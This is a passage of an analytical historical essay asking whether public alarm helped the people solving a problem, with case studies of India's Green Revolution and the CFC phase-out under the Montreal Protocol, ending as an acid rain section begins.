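Public health lost out when the Foundation dismantled its International Health Division in 1951 and put agriculture at the centre of its work. Rockefeller told a review commission that year that hunger had replaced disease as the basic problem. The Archive Center also attributes the shift to the success of the Mexican programme, so alarm was only part of the reason. But anyone who counts the growth of crop research as a gain from the warnings should also count the health programmes it displaced.

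### India changes its farm policy

By the early 1960s, India's policies were holding back its harvests. Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister until his death in 1964, hoped to raise output through land reform and cooperatives, and called reliance on fertiliser "a dangerous tendency". In *Ideas, Interests and Institutions in Policy Change*, Varshney (1988) used government documents and interviews with the people involved to work out why these policies changed.

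India's food ministers had been asking for better prices and more technology since 1956. In 1959 a team of Ford Foundation experts supported them with a report that warned the Indian government of a "food crisis" and listed remedies. This led to a pilot project in 13 districts.

After Nehru died, his successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, made Chidambaram Subramaniam food minister. Subramaniam, who had run the steel ministry, concluded that Indian farming lost money. Farmers would not buy fertiliser and better seed unless they could sell their grain at a profit. He took a paper on prices to the cabinet in June 1964. By January 1965 the government had created one body to recommend farm prices and another to buy grain at those prices. Subramaniam also reorganised agricultural research and raised scientists' pay.

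The finance minister, T. T. Krishnamachari, objected that higher food prices would anger city workers. The Planning Commission objected to the cost of imported fertiliser. India already expected to be short of 1,550 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) in foreign exchange over its next five-year plan, and Subramaniam's ministry wanted another 1,100 crore. In September 1965 the planners called for a return to Nehru's methods.

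American food aid had made it easier to put off reform. Under the Public Law 480 programme, India bought American wheat on easy terms, partly in rupees, and used it to supply the cities. The wheat was cheaper than India's own, so the government could avoid the political trouble of buying grain from Indian farmers. Linnér notes that aid of this kind pushed down prices for farmers in recipient countries. Food aid, itself a response to the fear of hunger, was therefore weakening the incentive to grow more food.

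### Brown's cable

Lester Brown, a 31-year-old analyst at the US Department of Agriculture, arrived in Delhi in autumn 1965 to help review India's farm plans. *U.S.-India* (The Globalist, 2014), an extract from his memoir, describes what he found. An oil executive told him that diesel sales for irrigation pumps had nearly doubled. A duck hunter at the embassy had cancelled his holiday because the lake was dry. An agronomist complained that the soil crumbled out of his sampling tool.

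From these hints and newspaper reports of local droughts, Brown estimated that the harvest would fall at least 10 million tons short of the official demand figure of 95 million, according to The Packer's *How an American With a Knack for Math Saved India From Famine*. He worried that overestimating the shortfall would waste American resources and that underestimating it could lead to famine. The shortfall turned out to be larger than his minimum estimate. Brown puts the final harvest at 77 million tons, and Varshney puts it at 72.3 million.

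Brown's cable went to Washington on 10 November. Twelve days later he was in Rome, drafting an agreement between Subramaniam and the US agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman. India would guarantee farmers a minimum price, spread the dwarf wheats faster and let private companies make more fertiliser. In return, the United States would send grain. About 600 ships carried a fifth of the American wheat crop to India. President Lyndon Johnson released the shipments month by month, depending on India's progress, a policy that became known as the "short tether".

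Subramaniam had proposed the main reforms to Indian agriculture 17 months before Brown's cable, and the new price institutions had been running since January. These dates count against Brown's claim that the crisis and American pressure changed Indian agriculture, and against Johnson and the World Bank, who also claimed credit. Subramaniam said that Johnson "was telling us nothing new". He was not a neutral witness, but his speeches from 1964 support him.

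Varshney does think outsiders affected how quickly India carried out the policy. The new seeds needed imported fertiliser, and without foreign money the change would have been much slower. The Rockefeller Foundation provided the foreign currency for 18,000 tons of wheat seed in 1966, after Indian officials had planned to import only 5,000. It had also been building up Indian agricultural science since 1954, so trained people were available to test the seeds.

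The short-tether policy may also have done some harm. Subramaniam complained that Johnson's speeches helped his opponents, who could accuse him of taking American orders. By the spring of 1966 Johnson's State and Agriculture Departments believed that the reforms were in place, but he kept the policy for another year. Varshney cites research suggesting that the real reason by then was India's criticism of the Vietnam War. In November 1966 Subramaniam warned that India would run out of stocks by mid-January unless it received 2 million tons at once.

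Brown's warning therefore probably helped the solvers, mainly by bringing grain and money while their policy was already under way but still contested. It worked quickly because it gave a quantity and a date to officials who had ships and wheat.

### The Paddocks and Ehrlich

*Famine 1975!* (1967), by the brothers William and Paul Paddock, borrowed triage from battlefield medicine, in which doctors leave the most badly wounded to die and treat those they can save. The Paddocks put India in the group that could not be saved, and wrote that keeping famine out of India in the 1970s would be "beyond the resources of the United States".

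The following year, Ehrlich predicted mass starvation with equal certainty. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes his book's prologue, which said it would happen "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Anyone who believed this had little reason to fund a crash programme in plant breeding, because under the investment rule such a forecast puts the chance of success close to zero.

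The US government does not seem to have taken the Paddocks' advice on triage. In the spring of 1968 American wheat was plentiful and cheap, and US officials, influenced more by farm surpluses than by triage, asked India to take more food aid than it had requested.

India's harvests soon made the Paddocks look wrong. These are Varshney's figures:

| Crop year | Grain output (million tons) |
|---|---|
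| 1965–66 | 72.3 |
| 1966–67 | 74.2 |
| 1967–68 | 95.0 |
| 1970–71 | 108.4 |

The rise of 50 per cent in five years overstates the effect of the new wheat, because the first two years were droughts. Varshney argues, probably rightly, that weather alone could not explain the jump of nearly 21 million tons in 1967–68, but neither could the seeds alone. They covered 1.9 million hectares in 1966–67 and 15.4 million by 1970–71, out of about 130 million under crops. Even if they had already covered 15.4 million hectares in 1967–68, each of those hectares would have had to yield an extra 1.35 tons to account for the whole increase. Average output in the drought year was little more than half a ton per hectare of cropland. Much of the early increase must have come from the return of the monsoon, with the seeds contributing more later.

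Ehrlich's book came too late to affect any of this. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* reports that readers ignored it at first, although it later sold millions of copies. American opinion did shift in these years. First Things' *Paul Ehrlich, False Prophet* reports that about 30 per cent of Americans worried about world population growth in 1965, and that 87 per cent considered population a problem in their own country in 1971. The two figures answer different questions, and the first predates the book, so they cannot show how much of the change was due to Ehrlich.

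Ehrlich directed this concern towards limiting births. In 1968 he helped found Zero Population Growth, a campaign group now called Population Connection (Nater, 2026, *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing*). His warning may have helped people working on contraception, but they were a different group from the wheat breeders.

### Paying for the research centres

If the alarm of the late 1960s helped plant scientists, the effect is most likely to show in funding for international research. By 1969 there were four international research centres, in Mexico, the Philippines, Nigeria and Colombia. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations gave them $2.3 million that year and could not afford to expand them alone.

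In April Harrar invited the heads of the main aid agencies to the Foundation's villa at Bellagio, on Lake Como. The agricultural economist Hardin recalls in *Lowell S. Hardin* that the meeting's only aim was to help solve the world food crisis. His Ford Foundation colleague Forrest Hill told the guests that poor countries would ideally build up their own research and education, but that there was no time to wait. The language of crisis clearly helped bring the agency heads together.

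Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, was persuaded instead by the returns on rice research. When the scientists described returns of more than 50 per cent, he stood up and promised to help raise the money if their centres could produce results like that. Hill had also told the meeting that Indian farmers wanted the new wheat so badly that guards had to protect the seed plots from thieves. Two years later the donors formed the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR), under the World Bank's leadership. By the time Hardin wrote his account, it had 64 donors and an annual budget of more than $450 million.

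Alarm alone had not produced this money earlier. Gary Toenniessen, who led the Rockefeller Foundation's food work for many years, told the Foundation that most government donors in the 1960s preferred food aid to research. Food aid helped American farmers and shippers, whereas research on foreign rice might eventually lose them customers. Fear of famine strengthened the case for acting, and the easiest way to act was to ship surplus grain. The scientists won support for research only when they had results to show. Hardin and Toenniessen both worked for the foundations that organised the meeting, so they may overstate its importance, but neither had an obvious reason to play down the role of fear.

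### Fertiliser in Africa

Borlaug did not see himself as an opponent of those who warned about population. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, he described the Green Revolution as a temporary reprieve and said that population control was also essential (Kovarik, 2026, *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*), a view Ehrlich shared.

Borlaug later blamed environmentalists' lobbying for a loss of donor support for fertiliser in Africa during the 1980s. If he was right, alarm directly hindered a technical remedy, because dwarf wheat and similar crops depend on fertiliser for most of their advantage.

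Borlaug's charge is plausible but hard to prove. African governments were cutting fertiliser subsidies in the same decade, often because they were in debt and lenders wanted smaller budgets. Bad roads also made fertiliser expensive on farms. India's experience shows that a country can use very little fertiliser without any environmental campaign against it. In 1964 Indian farmers used 2 to 3 tons per thousand hectares, compared with 124 in Japan, mainly because India lacked foreign currency and Nehru preferred manure. Better evidence for Borlaug's claim would be letters or minutes in which donors gave environmental objections as their reason for withdrawing. His own word is not enough, since he was campaigning for fertiliser at the time.

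### Was there a famine to avert?

Pielke and Linnér doubt the assumption behind all of this, that the new crops prevented famine. They point out that, except in China, famine deaths in the 1960s were not unusually high compared with earlier decades. China's famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced reorganisation of farming and industry, and better wheat would not have corrected that policy.

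Work by the economist Amartya Sen supports their argument. He showed that people can starve even when there is enough food, because they cannot afford to buy it. A forecast that compares only total grain with total population misses this. The historian Nick Cullather argues that the phrase "Green Revolution" made two decades of scattered and sometimes conflicting projects look like a single plan. If he is right, it is unclear which projects to leave out when asking what would have happened without the Green Revolution.

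Famines became less deadly after *The Population Bomb*. Econlib (2014) cites the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, who lists six famines that each killed more than a million people in the fifty years before the book. The worst on his list since then, in North Korea in the 1990s, killed between 600,000 and a million. But we would see this decline whether the new crops prevented famines or the danger had been exaggerated, which is the usual difficulty in judging a warning that may have helped prevent what it predicted.

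India's grain output grew by an average of 2.7 per cent a year both before the mid-1960s and in the two decades after. The long-run trend shows no acceleration, which fits Pielke and Linnér's argument. Varshney answers that the source of the growth had changed. Until the 1960s India had grown more food mostly by ploughing more land, but by the middle of the decade almost no new land was left. If yields had stayed flat while the population grew by 2.3 per cent a year, grain per person would have fallen by about a fifth in ten years. On this view, farmers needed the new seeds just to keep output growing at the earlier rate.

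A fall of that size would have left India much less able to withstand a bad monsoon, though famine would not have been certain, because India could have imported more food or distributed it better. In 1966 and 1967 American grain made up the shortfall, because dwarf wheat still covered very little land. In 1987–88 India had one of the worst droughts of the century and got through it largely on its own stocks, which higher yields had helped to build. The new crops probably prevented serious hunger in India, but later and on a smaller scale than in the popular story. These figures do not support the claim that hundreds of millions would otherwise have died.

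### The argument after Ehrlich's death

Ehrlich's death in March 2026 reopened the dispute, which was mostly about whether he had been right. Kovarik, a historian of environmental communication, called Ehrlich's predictions overstated but "at least plausible at the time". Population Connection's *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death* argues that he could not have foreseen how well the Green Revolution would work.

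That defence is only partly convincing. The Ehrlichs wrote the book after visiting Delhi in 1966, during the drought, when pessimism was understandable. But in March 1968, two months before it came out, William Gaud, the head of the US aid agency, was already announcing record harvests in India and Pakistan. Ehrlich had also said that no programme could succeed, which went further than failing to predict the new wheat.

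Critics have focused on what the warning encouraged. India sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, and sometimes required the operation for a ration card, as Demsas notes. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says the Ehrlichs' work encouraged that campaign and China's one-child policy, but also helped make contraception more widely available. It is uncertain how much *The Population Bomb*, a single American book, influenced either government. Foreign foundations had supported birth control projects in India since the early 1950s, and the Population Council was more than 15 years old when the book appeared.

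## Historical records: ozone depletion and the replacement of CFCs

The leading CFC manufacturer began looking for substitutes only after Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, whereas wheat breeders were at work before the famous famine warnings appeared. The ozone case is therefore much stronger support for the view that warnings help the people who solve the problem. But manufacturers gave up the search around 1981 and resumed it about five years later, so the warning alone cannot explain when they did the work.

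### How a harmless gas destroys ozone

CFCs are small molecules made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. A team at General Motors led by Thomas Midgley turned them into commercial refrigerants around 1930. Earlier refrigerators had used ammonia and other gases that could poison people or explode if they leaked, whereas CFCs are nonflammable and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later used them to propel hairspray, blow bubbles into foam and clean electronic circuits. Output of the two main types grew from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974, according to Schummer.

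The stability that made CFCs safe to handle also made them a danger to the ozone layer. Rain does not wash them out of the air and nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they last for decades and slowly drift up into the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up. There, high-energy ultraviolet light that does not reach the lower atmosphere knocks chlorine atoms off them.

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O₃). It forms in the stratosphere when ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen (O₂) into single atoms, which then join other O₂ molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn, skin cancer and cataracts. A chlorine atom (Cl) destroys it in two steps:

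Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

First, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from the ozone. Then a loose oxygen atom pulls that atom away, which frees the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy hundreds of thousands of ozone molecules, as the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021). Andersen, interviewed with her, is an economist who joined the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1986 to prepare for the ozone treaty. Scientists at first expected an ozone loss of only a few per cent over a century.

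### The supersonic airliner

Americans had already had one scare about the ozone layer. In the late 1960s the US government was developing a supersonic airliner that would fly in the stratosphere. Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that nitrogen oxides from its engines would destroy ozone. In 1971 somebody leaked a draft of his article to the *New York Times*. According to Lambright's *NASA and the Environment* (2005), Johnston warned in the draft of enough extra radiation to cause blindness. Congress cancelled the aircraft that year, but environmentalists had also attacked it for its sonic boom, so the ozone warning was at most part of the reason.

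The Department of Transportation kept its four-year Climate Impact Assessment Program, which studied how such aircraft would affect the climate and the ozone layer. By late 1974 an official at the National Science Foundation thought this had probably given the department more experience with such problems than any other agency. NASA also took an interest. Its leaders had seen the airliner cancelled and feared that the Space Shuttle would be next. In 1973 a report they had commissioned found that the Shuttle would release chlorine into the stratosphere. Staff at the Johnson Space Center tried to suppress the report, but headquarters overruled them, published it and set up an office to study the problem.

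The earlier controversy therefore gave research on CFCs a head start. Researchers already knew that a small amount of the right substance could destroy a lot of ozone, because Johnston and the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen had argued this about nitrogen oxides. Molina and Rowland finished their main work in four months, using reaction data that others had published. Johnston also helped train Robert Watson, a British chemist who worked under him at Berkeley and later ran NASA's ozone research.

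Another essential contribution came from a scientist who thought CFCs were harmless. In 1971 James Lovelock, a British scientist, sailed towards Antarctica and found CFCs in the air all the way. He wanted to use them to trace the movement of air. A British funding agency had rejected his proposal because its experts did not believe anyone could measure such tiny amounts.

### Money for atmospheric science

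Molina and Rowland's paper appeared in *Nature* in June 1974, and the press took little notice until the autumn. Andersen recalls that scientists at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, recognised the paper's importance, and that the chemical industry then made it newsworthy by attacking it. He calls the attack "a tremendous good fortune".

Congress held its first hearings that December. Frank Moss, the senator who chaired NASA's oversight committee, concluded that perhaps no more than a hundred people in the world were working on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere. In June 1975 Congress gave NASA a permanent duty to study it. These are Lambright's figures for what followed:

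| Period | NASA money for ozone research | Public alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 1976 | $7.5 million | High |
| Fiscal year 1977 | $11.6 million | High, but fading |
| Early 1980s | $20–30 million a year | Low |
| 1987 | About $100 million, including satellites | High again |

The 1987 figure is not comparable with the others because they leave out satellite development, for which Congress provided a further $115.5 million at the start. Inflation also accounts for some of the growth, since American prices rose by about 70 per cent between 1976 and 1982. Even so, the research budget grew substantially in real terms while public interest was falling, and the organisation created in response to the alarm continued after the alarm had faded. Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, opposed new regulation but was willing to pay for basic research.

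NASA had motives besides fear. It needed to defend the Shuttle and wanted a new mission, and it competed with another agency for this one. But Congress probably would not have created the mission in 1975 without the warning about CFCs.

Industry paid for some of the science too. *The CFC Ban and DuPont's Regulatory Strategy* (Maxwell, 1997) describes how DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, organised a programme of academic research through its trade association. NASA alone controlled about 70 per cent of federal spending on ozone research, so Multinational Monitor (1990) was roughly right overall when it complained that the evidence against CFCs had accumulated "with little help from industry". But the complaint is too harsh about the later expeditions to Antarctica, because the trade association contributed to them.

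### Spray cans

Rowland and Molina called for a boycott of CFC sprays in September 1974. In February 1975, an episode of the television comedy *All in the Family* included a warning that spray cans would "destroy the ozone layer and kill us all". The household products company S. C. Johnson announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and by August makers of CFC-free sprays were campaigning against their competitors' products, according to the timeline in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues.

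Regulators began with the CFC uses that were easiest to replace. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, explain that federal officials divided CFC uses into "nonessential" ones, which had substitutes, and essential ones, such as refrigeration. The December 1978 ban covered only the nonessential uses, so it required little invention.

However, alarm about aerosols, and the ban that followed, gave CFC manufacturers a reason to look for other customers. Andersen and colleagues find that worldwide emissions of ozone-depleting substances stayed flat from 1975 to 1984, because producers made up for lost aerosol sales by promoting new uses, including a CFC solvent for the electronics and aerospace industries. Emissions then rose quickly until 1987. The new customers would later need substitutes as well.

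### DuPont stops, then starts again

DuPont began looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s. According to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, by 1976 the company had identified HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine, as a replacement for its most popular refrigerant, and in 1980 it patented a way of making it. The company published its findings that year. DuPont (1986) summarised them in a position statement, saying that several compounds met its environmental safety criteria but had suitable physical properties for only some of the existing uses.

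Chemists had known of these compounds, on paper or in the laboratory, for decades. They knew that a good substitute would have to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. But companies lacked a cheap way to make most of these compounds in bulk, evidence that they were safe to breathe, and equipment designed to use them.

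Manufacturers stopped researching substitutes for CFCs around 1981. Dugoua, drawing on the work of the historian Edward Parson, reports that they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation that would make anyone buy them. The timing supports this explanation. The EPA proposed an immediate freeze on CFC production in October 1980, but Reagan won the presidential election the following month and his appointees put the proposal on hold. The campaign group Greenpeace similarly claims in *Du Pont* that the company suspended research once Reagan took office because it knew there would be no political pressure.

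Doubts about the science are a weaker explanation. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences report suggested that the threat was smaller than people had thought, but the companies had already stopped work by then. Public alarm had also faded, so the episode does not fully separate the effect of fear from that of expected regulation. But a published warning, a patented process and a list of candidate chemicals were not enough to keep the work going. In terms of the investment rule, the probability of a market had fallen while most of the cost was still to come.

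A lawsuit revived the prospect of regulation. In 1977 Congress had amended the Clean Air Act to say that the EPA "shall" regulate anything it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger the public. The amendment did not require proof. The EPA had acknowledged the danger in its 1980 proposal, and the NRDC argued that this gave the agency a legal duty to act. The group threatened to sue in 1983 and sued in November 1984. Lee Thomas, who took over the EPA in early 1985, agreed to negotiate, and that December the agency promised more research, a series of workshops and support for international talks.

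The lawsuit came six months before the news of the Antarctic ozone hole. Pielke and Betsill use these dates to argue that the lawsuit brought the EPA back to the issue, not the discovery of the hole, as is commonly believed. They are right about what restarted the process, but the settlement did not commit anyone to cutting CFCs, and governments agreed to cuts only after the hole had become famous.

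In 1986 DuPont began to prepare for new rules. Joseph Glas, who ran its Freon division, wrote that the company had "recently reviewed and updated" its earlier work on substitutes and would share its assessment with the EPA and customers. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) records that the chemical industry as a whole moved from opposing a binding treaty to supporting one.

Pielke suggests that DuPont backed regulation because it already had an alternative to sell. That may be part of the reason, but the company had held the same patent in 1981, when it stopped work on alternatives. It was also far from having a finished product. In March 1988 DuPont officials said they hoped to have alternative refrigerants within five years, but still had to test them for toxicity and build factories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

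### The hole over Antarctica

The warning had produced a research programme with satellites, but the most important observation came from an older project, the British Antarctic Survey's ground measurements of ozone at Halley Bay, which began in 1957. In 1982 Joseph Farman, who led the work, saw that ozone had fallen steeply during the Antarctic spring. He suspected a faulty instrument, partly because NASA had reported nothing similar, so he ordered a new one and checked a second station about 1,000 miles away. He published the finding in May 1985 and blamed CFCs.

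NASA's satellite had also recorded the ozone loss, but NASA's scientists had assumed that the strange readings were errors because existing models predicted a gradual decline. They had started to change their minds and were preparing their own paper when Farman's came out. The satellite then proved very useful for publicity, as television news repeatedly showed its colour images of a hole the size of the continental United States.

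Molina and Rowland had not predicted anything like the ozone hole. Their original model overestimated how fast CFCs would thin the ozone layer worldwide. They had also knowingly left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, because nobody understood them, and these reactions later turned out to explain the hole.

Solomon, then 29 and working at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), worked out how chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrochloric acid and chlorine nitrate. Laboratory chemists had noticed these reacting on the walls of their glass tubes but had ignored it because the atmosphere has no such walls. Solomon realised that Antarctica is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, and that the reaction could happen on the surfaces of cloud particles. During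 the dark winter, the two compounds react on the clouds and produce molecular chlorine. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the molecules into single chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone very quickly.

Other scientists thought winds were moving the ozone around. To settle the question, Watson and his colleagues decided in March 1986 to send a team to Antarctica, and Solomon led 13 people there that August. NASA provided most of the money. Her group used mirrors on the roof to reflect moonlight into an instrument, and measured chlorine dioxide, a sign of active chlorine, at about a hundred times the normal level.

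Solomon's team felt that the public was too worried to wait for peer review, so she held a press conference from Antarctica and said that they suspected a chemical cause. Despite her caveats, the chemical industry and many scientists thought the statement premature. Solomon remembers being "very cautious about spreading the word too early", which doesn't quite fit Lambright's account.

A second expedition in 1987 cost $10 million and involved 150 people from four countries. Instruments on a converted spy plane that flew into the hole showed that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above, was highest. This convinced most of the remaining doubters. The evidence came little more than two years after Farman's paper, in large part because of the money that followed the 1974 warning. Watson had been funding James Anderson, a Harvard scientist who had already built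 a balloon instrument and could adapt it for the aircraft. Without that earlier support, NASA would have had to find the people and develop the instruments after the emergency began.

### A treaty that put engineers to work

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a month before the second expedition's leaders announced their findings. Negotiators knew about the hole but did not yet have proof of its cause, so they agreed to review the cuts as the science improved.

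Andersen notes that cosmetic and convenience sprays still made up about 30 per cent of CFC use, so countries that had not banned them could achieve much of the treaty's initial 50 per cent cut without inventing anything. But companies could now see that stricter rules were likely. In March 1988 a NASA-led panel reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere. Days later DuPont promised to phase out CFCs but gave no date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. The EPA's Lee Thomas had argued from the start for a 95 per cent cut to make industry find substitutes sooner.

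The treaty also set up panels of experts to advise governments on science, environmental effects and technology. Andersen and Vic Buxton, a Canadian official, organised the technical panel. They recruited engineers from organisations that had already committed to protecting the ozone layer, and did not try to balance competing interests. They reasoned that people whose businesses needed a substitute would look harder for one than neutral observers would.

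This gave the panel unusual power to put its solutions into practice. One committee dealt with halons, firefighting chemicals that also destroy ozone. Its chair headed the American fire protection association that set the standards for where people used halons, so when the committee found an alternative, he could have the standard changed. Engineers from military suppliers who met through the panel invented a method of soldering circuits that left nothing to clean off, which removed the need for a CFC solvent. They patented it and let anyone use it for free. Andersen says these engineers would never otherwise have been allowed to work with their competitors. He is proud of the panel and may overrate it, but Solomon, who worked on the separate science panel, calls it a "master stroke".

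Rival manufacturers cooperated on safety testing as well. Eight CFC producers from several countries agreed to share toxicity results for HCFC-141b, a possible substitute. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reported that the tests would cost $2 million to $3 million, and that the companies hoped coordinating them would produce results in five years instead of six or seven. The companies still competed over how to manufacture the chemicals. Another *Industry Briefs* item described 12 producers sponsoring $6 million of outside research on the substitutes' environmental effects.

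Sharing toxicity data made sense because every company needed it and none could gain much by keeping it secret. The treaty had created a common deadline and a market large enough for several companies to succeed. Public laboratories also shared data. Motivated by the treaty's timetable, the US standards agency, NIST, started measuring the properties of possible refrigerants and gave the results to industry in a computer program.

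### How much did public pressure matter?

Solomon believes the public drove the whole process. She told Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Susan Solomon*, that American consumers destroyed the market for CFC sprays, which led industry to look for substitutes and governments to sign treaties. Pielke thinks the public hardly mattered. He notes that newspapers published very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985, when governments developed much of the policy. The *New York Times* ran about 20 in 1982, and ten leading newspapers around the world published fewer than that combined in every other year of the period. In a poll taken just after the treaty, Americans ranked ozone depletion 14th out of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half expressed serious concern about it.

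Pielke's figures rule out the idea that constant public outcry carried the issue from 1974 to 1987, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that alarm mattered at particular moments. The legal duty that the NRDC used against the EPA dates from August 1977, but members of Congress had introduced nearly the same wording in 1975, during the boycott and the hearings. Congress had therefore written the most important sentence before the quiet years began. Governments also made limited progress in those years. Their main agreement, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, contained no controls on CFCs.

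The poll is also weaker evidence than it looks. An issue can rank 14th and still worry tens of millions of people, and politicians may respond to ridicule as much as to polls. In May 1987 newspapers quoted Reagan's interior secretary, Donald Hodel, as suggesting that people could protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and suntan lotion. Environmentalists wore all three to press conferences, and Congress held hearings. Reagan then approved the American negotiating position, a 50 per cent cut. He also had a personal reason to take the matter seriously, since doctors had twice removed skin cancers from him.

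Solomon's account does not explain why companies stopped developing substitutes for refrigerants in 1981, after the boycott and the loss of the spray can market. Her argument better explains American foreign policy. The United States had banned CFC sprays at home, partly because of public pressure, and wanted other countries to do the same. Most European consumers did not join the boycott, and several of their governments resisted controls for longer.

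Andersen says that companies using CFCs "panicked" as soon as they heard about the ozone hole and rushed to find alternatives, but most of his examples date from after the treaty. In January 1988, the telephone company AT&T announced a solvent made from compounds found in oranges, lemons and pine trees, which could replace CFCs in cleaning about half of its electronics. Someone must have been developing it before the treaty was signed four months earlier, so fear of the hole or of coming rules had probably already led some users to look for substitutes. Customers also pressed some companies directly. A school class in Massachusetts wrote to McDonald's about its foam packaging, and the company surveyed its customers, found that they cared, and gave up CFC foam. But customer pressure cannot explain most of the research. Dugoua finds that patents on substitutes that consumers never encountered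 rose about as much as patents on substitutes overall.

### What happened to the scientists who warned

The chemical industry set up its own atmospheric science committee, which disputed every step of Molina and Rowland's argument and blamed volcanoes for chlorine in the stratosphere. According to Greenpeace, the chairman of DuPont called the theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975. From 1974, DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if it saw credible evidence of harm, which let the company sound responsible while it argued about what counted as credible.

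These campaigns probably delayed regulation more than they harmed the science. Molina and Rowland kept working on ozone, corrected their own mistakes and shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Crutzen in 1995. Official committees reviewing their theory left them out at first, but they did so for a reasonable purpose, to get an independent assessment.

Some others did less well. James McDonald, a physicist who had warned Congress about the supersonic airliner, also studied unidentified flying objects, which gave opponents an easy way to discredit him. In 1981 Donald Heath, who worked on NASA's satellites, told the EPA that his data showed a worldwide ozone loss of 1 per cent. Officials were unimpressed. "There was so much opposition to it; I sort of let it die," he said later. The political climate had discouraged him before anyone had properly tested his finding. A NASA review eventually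 concluded that his instruments had degraded, although ground stations did show losses in the north.

Watson believed CFCs were a serious threat, but in 1984 he sided with industry in asking for more research before further bans. This position may have helped his credibility when he later advised the American negotiators in Montreal. It also shows that a researcher funded because of a warning does not necessarily campaign for its conclusions.

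### Money, people and time

Atmospheric scientists received money within about 18 months of the warning. Engineers working on substitutes waited much longer for dependable support, and much of it came from CFC profits. The treaty limited supply, which made the remaining CFCs more expensive. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that the EPA expected the five American producers to gain about $7 billion in profits from the shortage. DuPont's CFC profits had already risen by half in 1987, and it said it would spend most of them on research into alternatives. CFC users were therefore paying for much of the search through the higher prices they paid to the companies that had created the problem.

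The number of atmospheric scientists working on ozone clearly grew. Moss counted a hundred in 1974, and may have chosen a low figure because he was arguing for a new programme, but Watson's workshops alone involved 150 in 1983 and 1984. In industry, most of the new people seem to have been chemists and engineers whose employers gave them a different problem. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes Michael Hayes, a chemist at Petroferm, a small Florida company, who had spent most of his career on petroleum. He and his team were now making a solvent to replace CFCs, and they hoped it would also make a profit. There is much less evidence that industrial chemists changed fields out of fear.

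The effect on speed is harder to estimate. If nobody had warned about CFCs in 1974, the British team would still have found the hole, because it had been taking measurements since 1957. But chemists would have started working out the cause in 1985, without a decade of research on chlorine in the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland's finding probably saved several years on the science alone. The public campaign mattered mainly through the aerosol ban, NASA's new duty and the 1977 law.

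It did not keep the search for substitutes going. In 1988 DuPont still needed roughly five years of testing and construction, about as long as it had paused its research. If it had continued that research after 1981, it might have had a new refrigerant ready when governments met in Montreal. Once there was a binding treaty, production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

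HFC-134a, which replaced a CFC in car air conditioners, does not destroy ozone, but over a century it warms the climate about 1,300 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The CFC had about eight times the warming effect of HFC-134a, so the change was still a large improvement. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs as well.

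## Historical records: acid rain and sulphur control

Engineers could already remove sulphur from power-station smoke before most people had heard of acid rain, so this case tests whether alarm can get an existing remedy used, and whether research money speeds that up. The United States studied acid rain for ten years before it passed a law. West Germany ordered its power stations to clean their smoke less than two years after a news magazine reported that the country's forests were dying. The forests survived, and scientists still disagree about why, but cutting sulphur had a large benefit that few people had been looking for.

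### How smoke acidifies a lake

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which forms sulphur dioxide (SO₂) when they burn. In clouds, this gas reacts with hydrogen peroxide to make sulphuric acid:

SO₂ + H₂O₂ → H₂SO₄

In *Acid Rain*, the geochemist Kulp explains that most acid rain falls in summer because hydrogen peroxide forms when sunlight acts on vapours from sources such as trees and car exhausts. Power stations and vehicles also give off nitrogen oxides, which turn into nitric acid. Wind can carry the gases across several countries before the acid falls in rain or snow.

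Chemists measure acidity on the pH scale, where a drop of one unit means ten times as much acid. Pure water has a pH of 7. According to *Acid rain in Europe and the United States* (Menz and Seip, 2004), rain that has absorbed only carbon dioxide has a pH of 5.6, and pollution typically lowers it to between 3.5 and 5.0.

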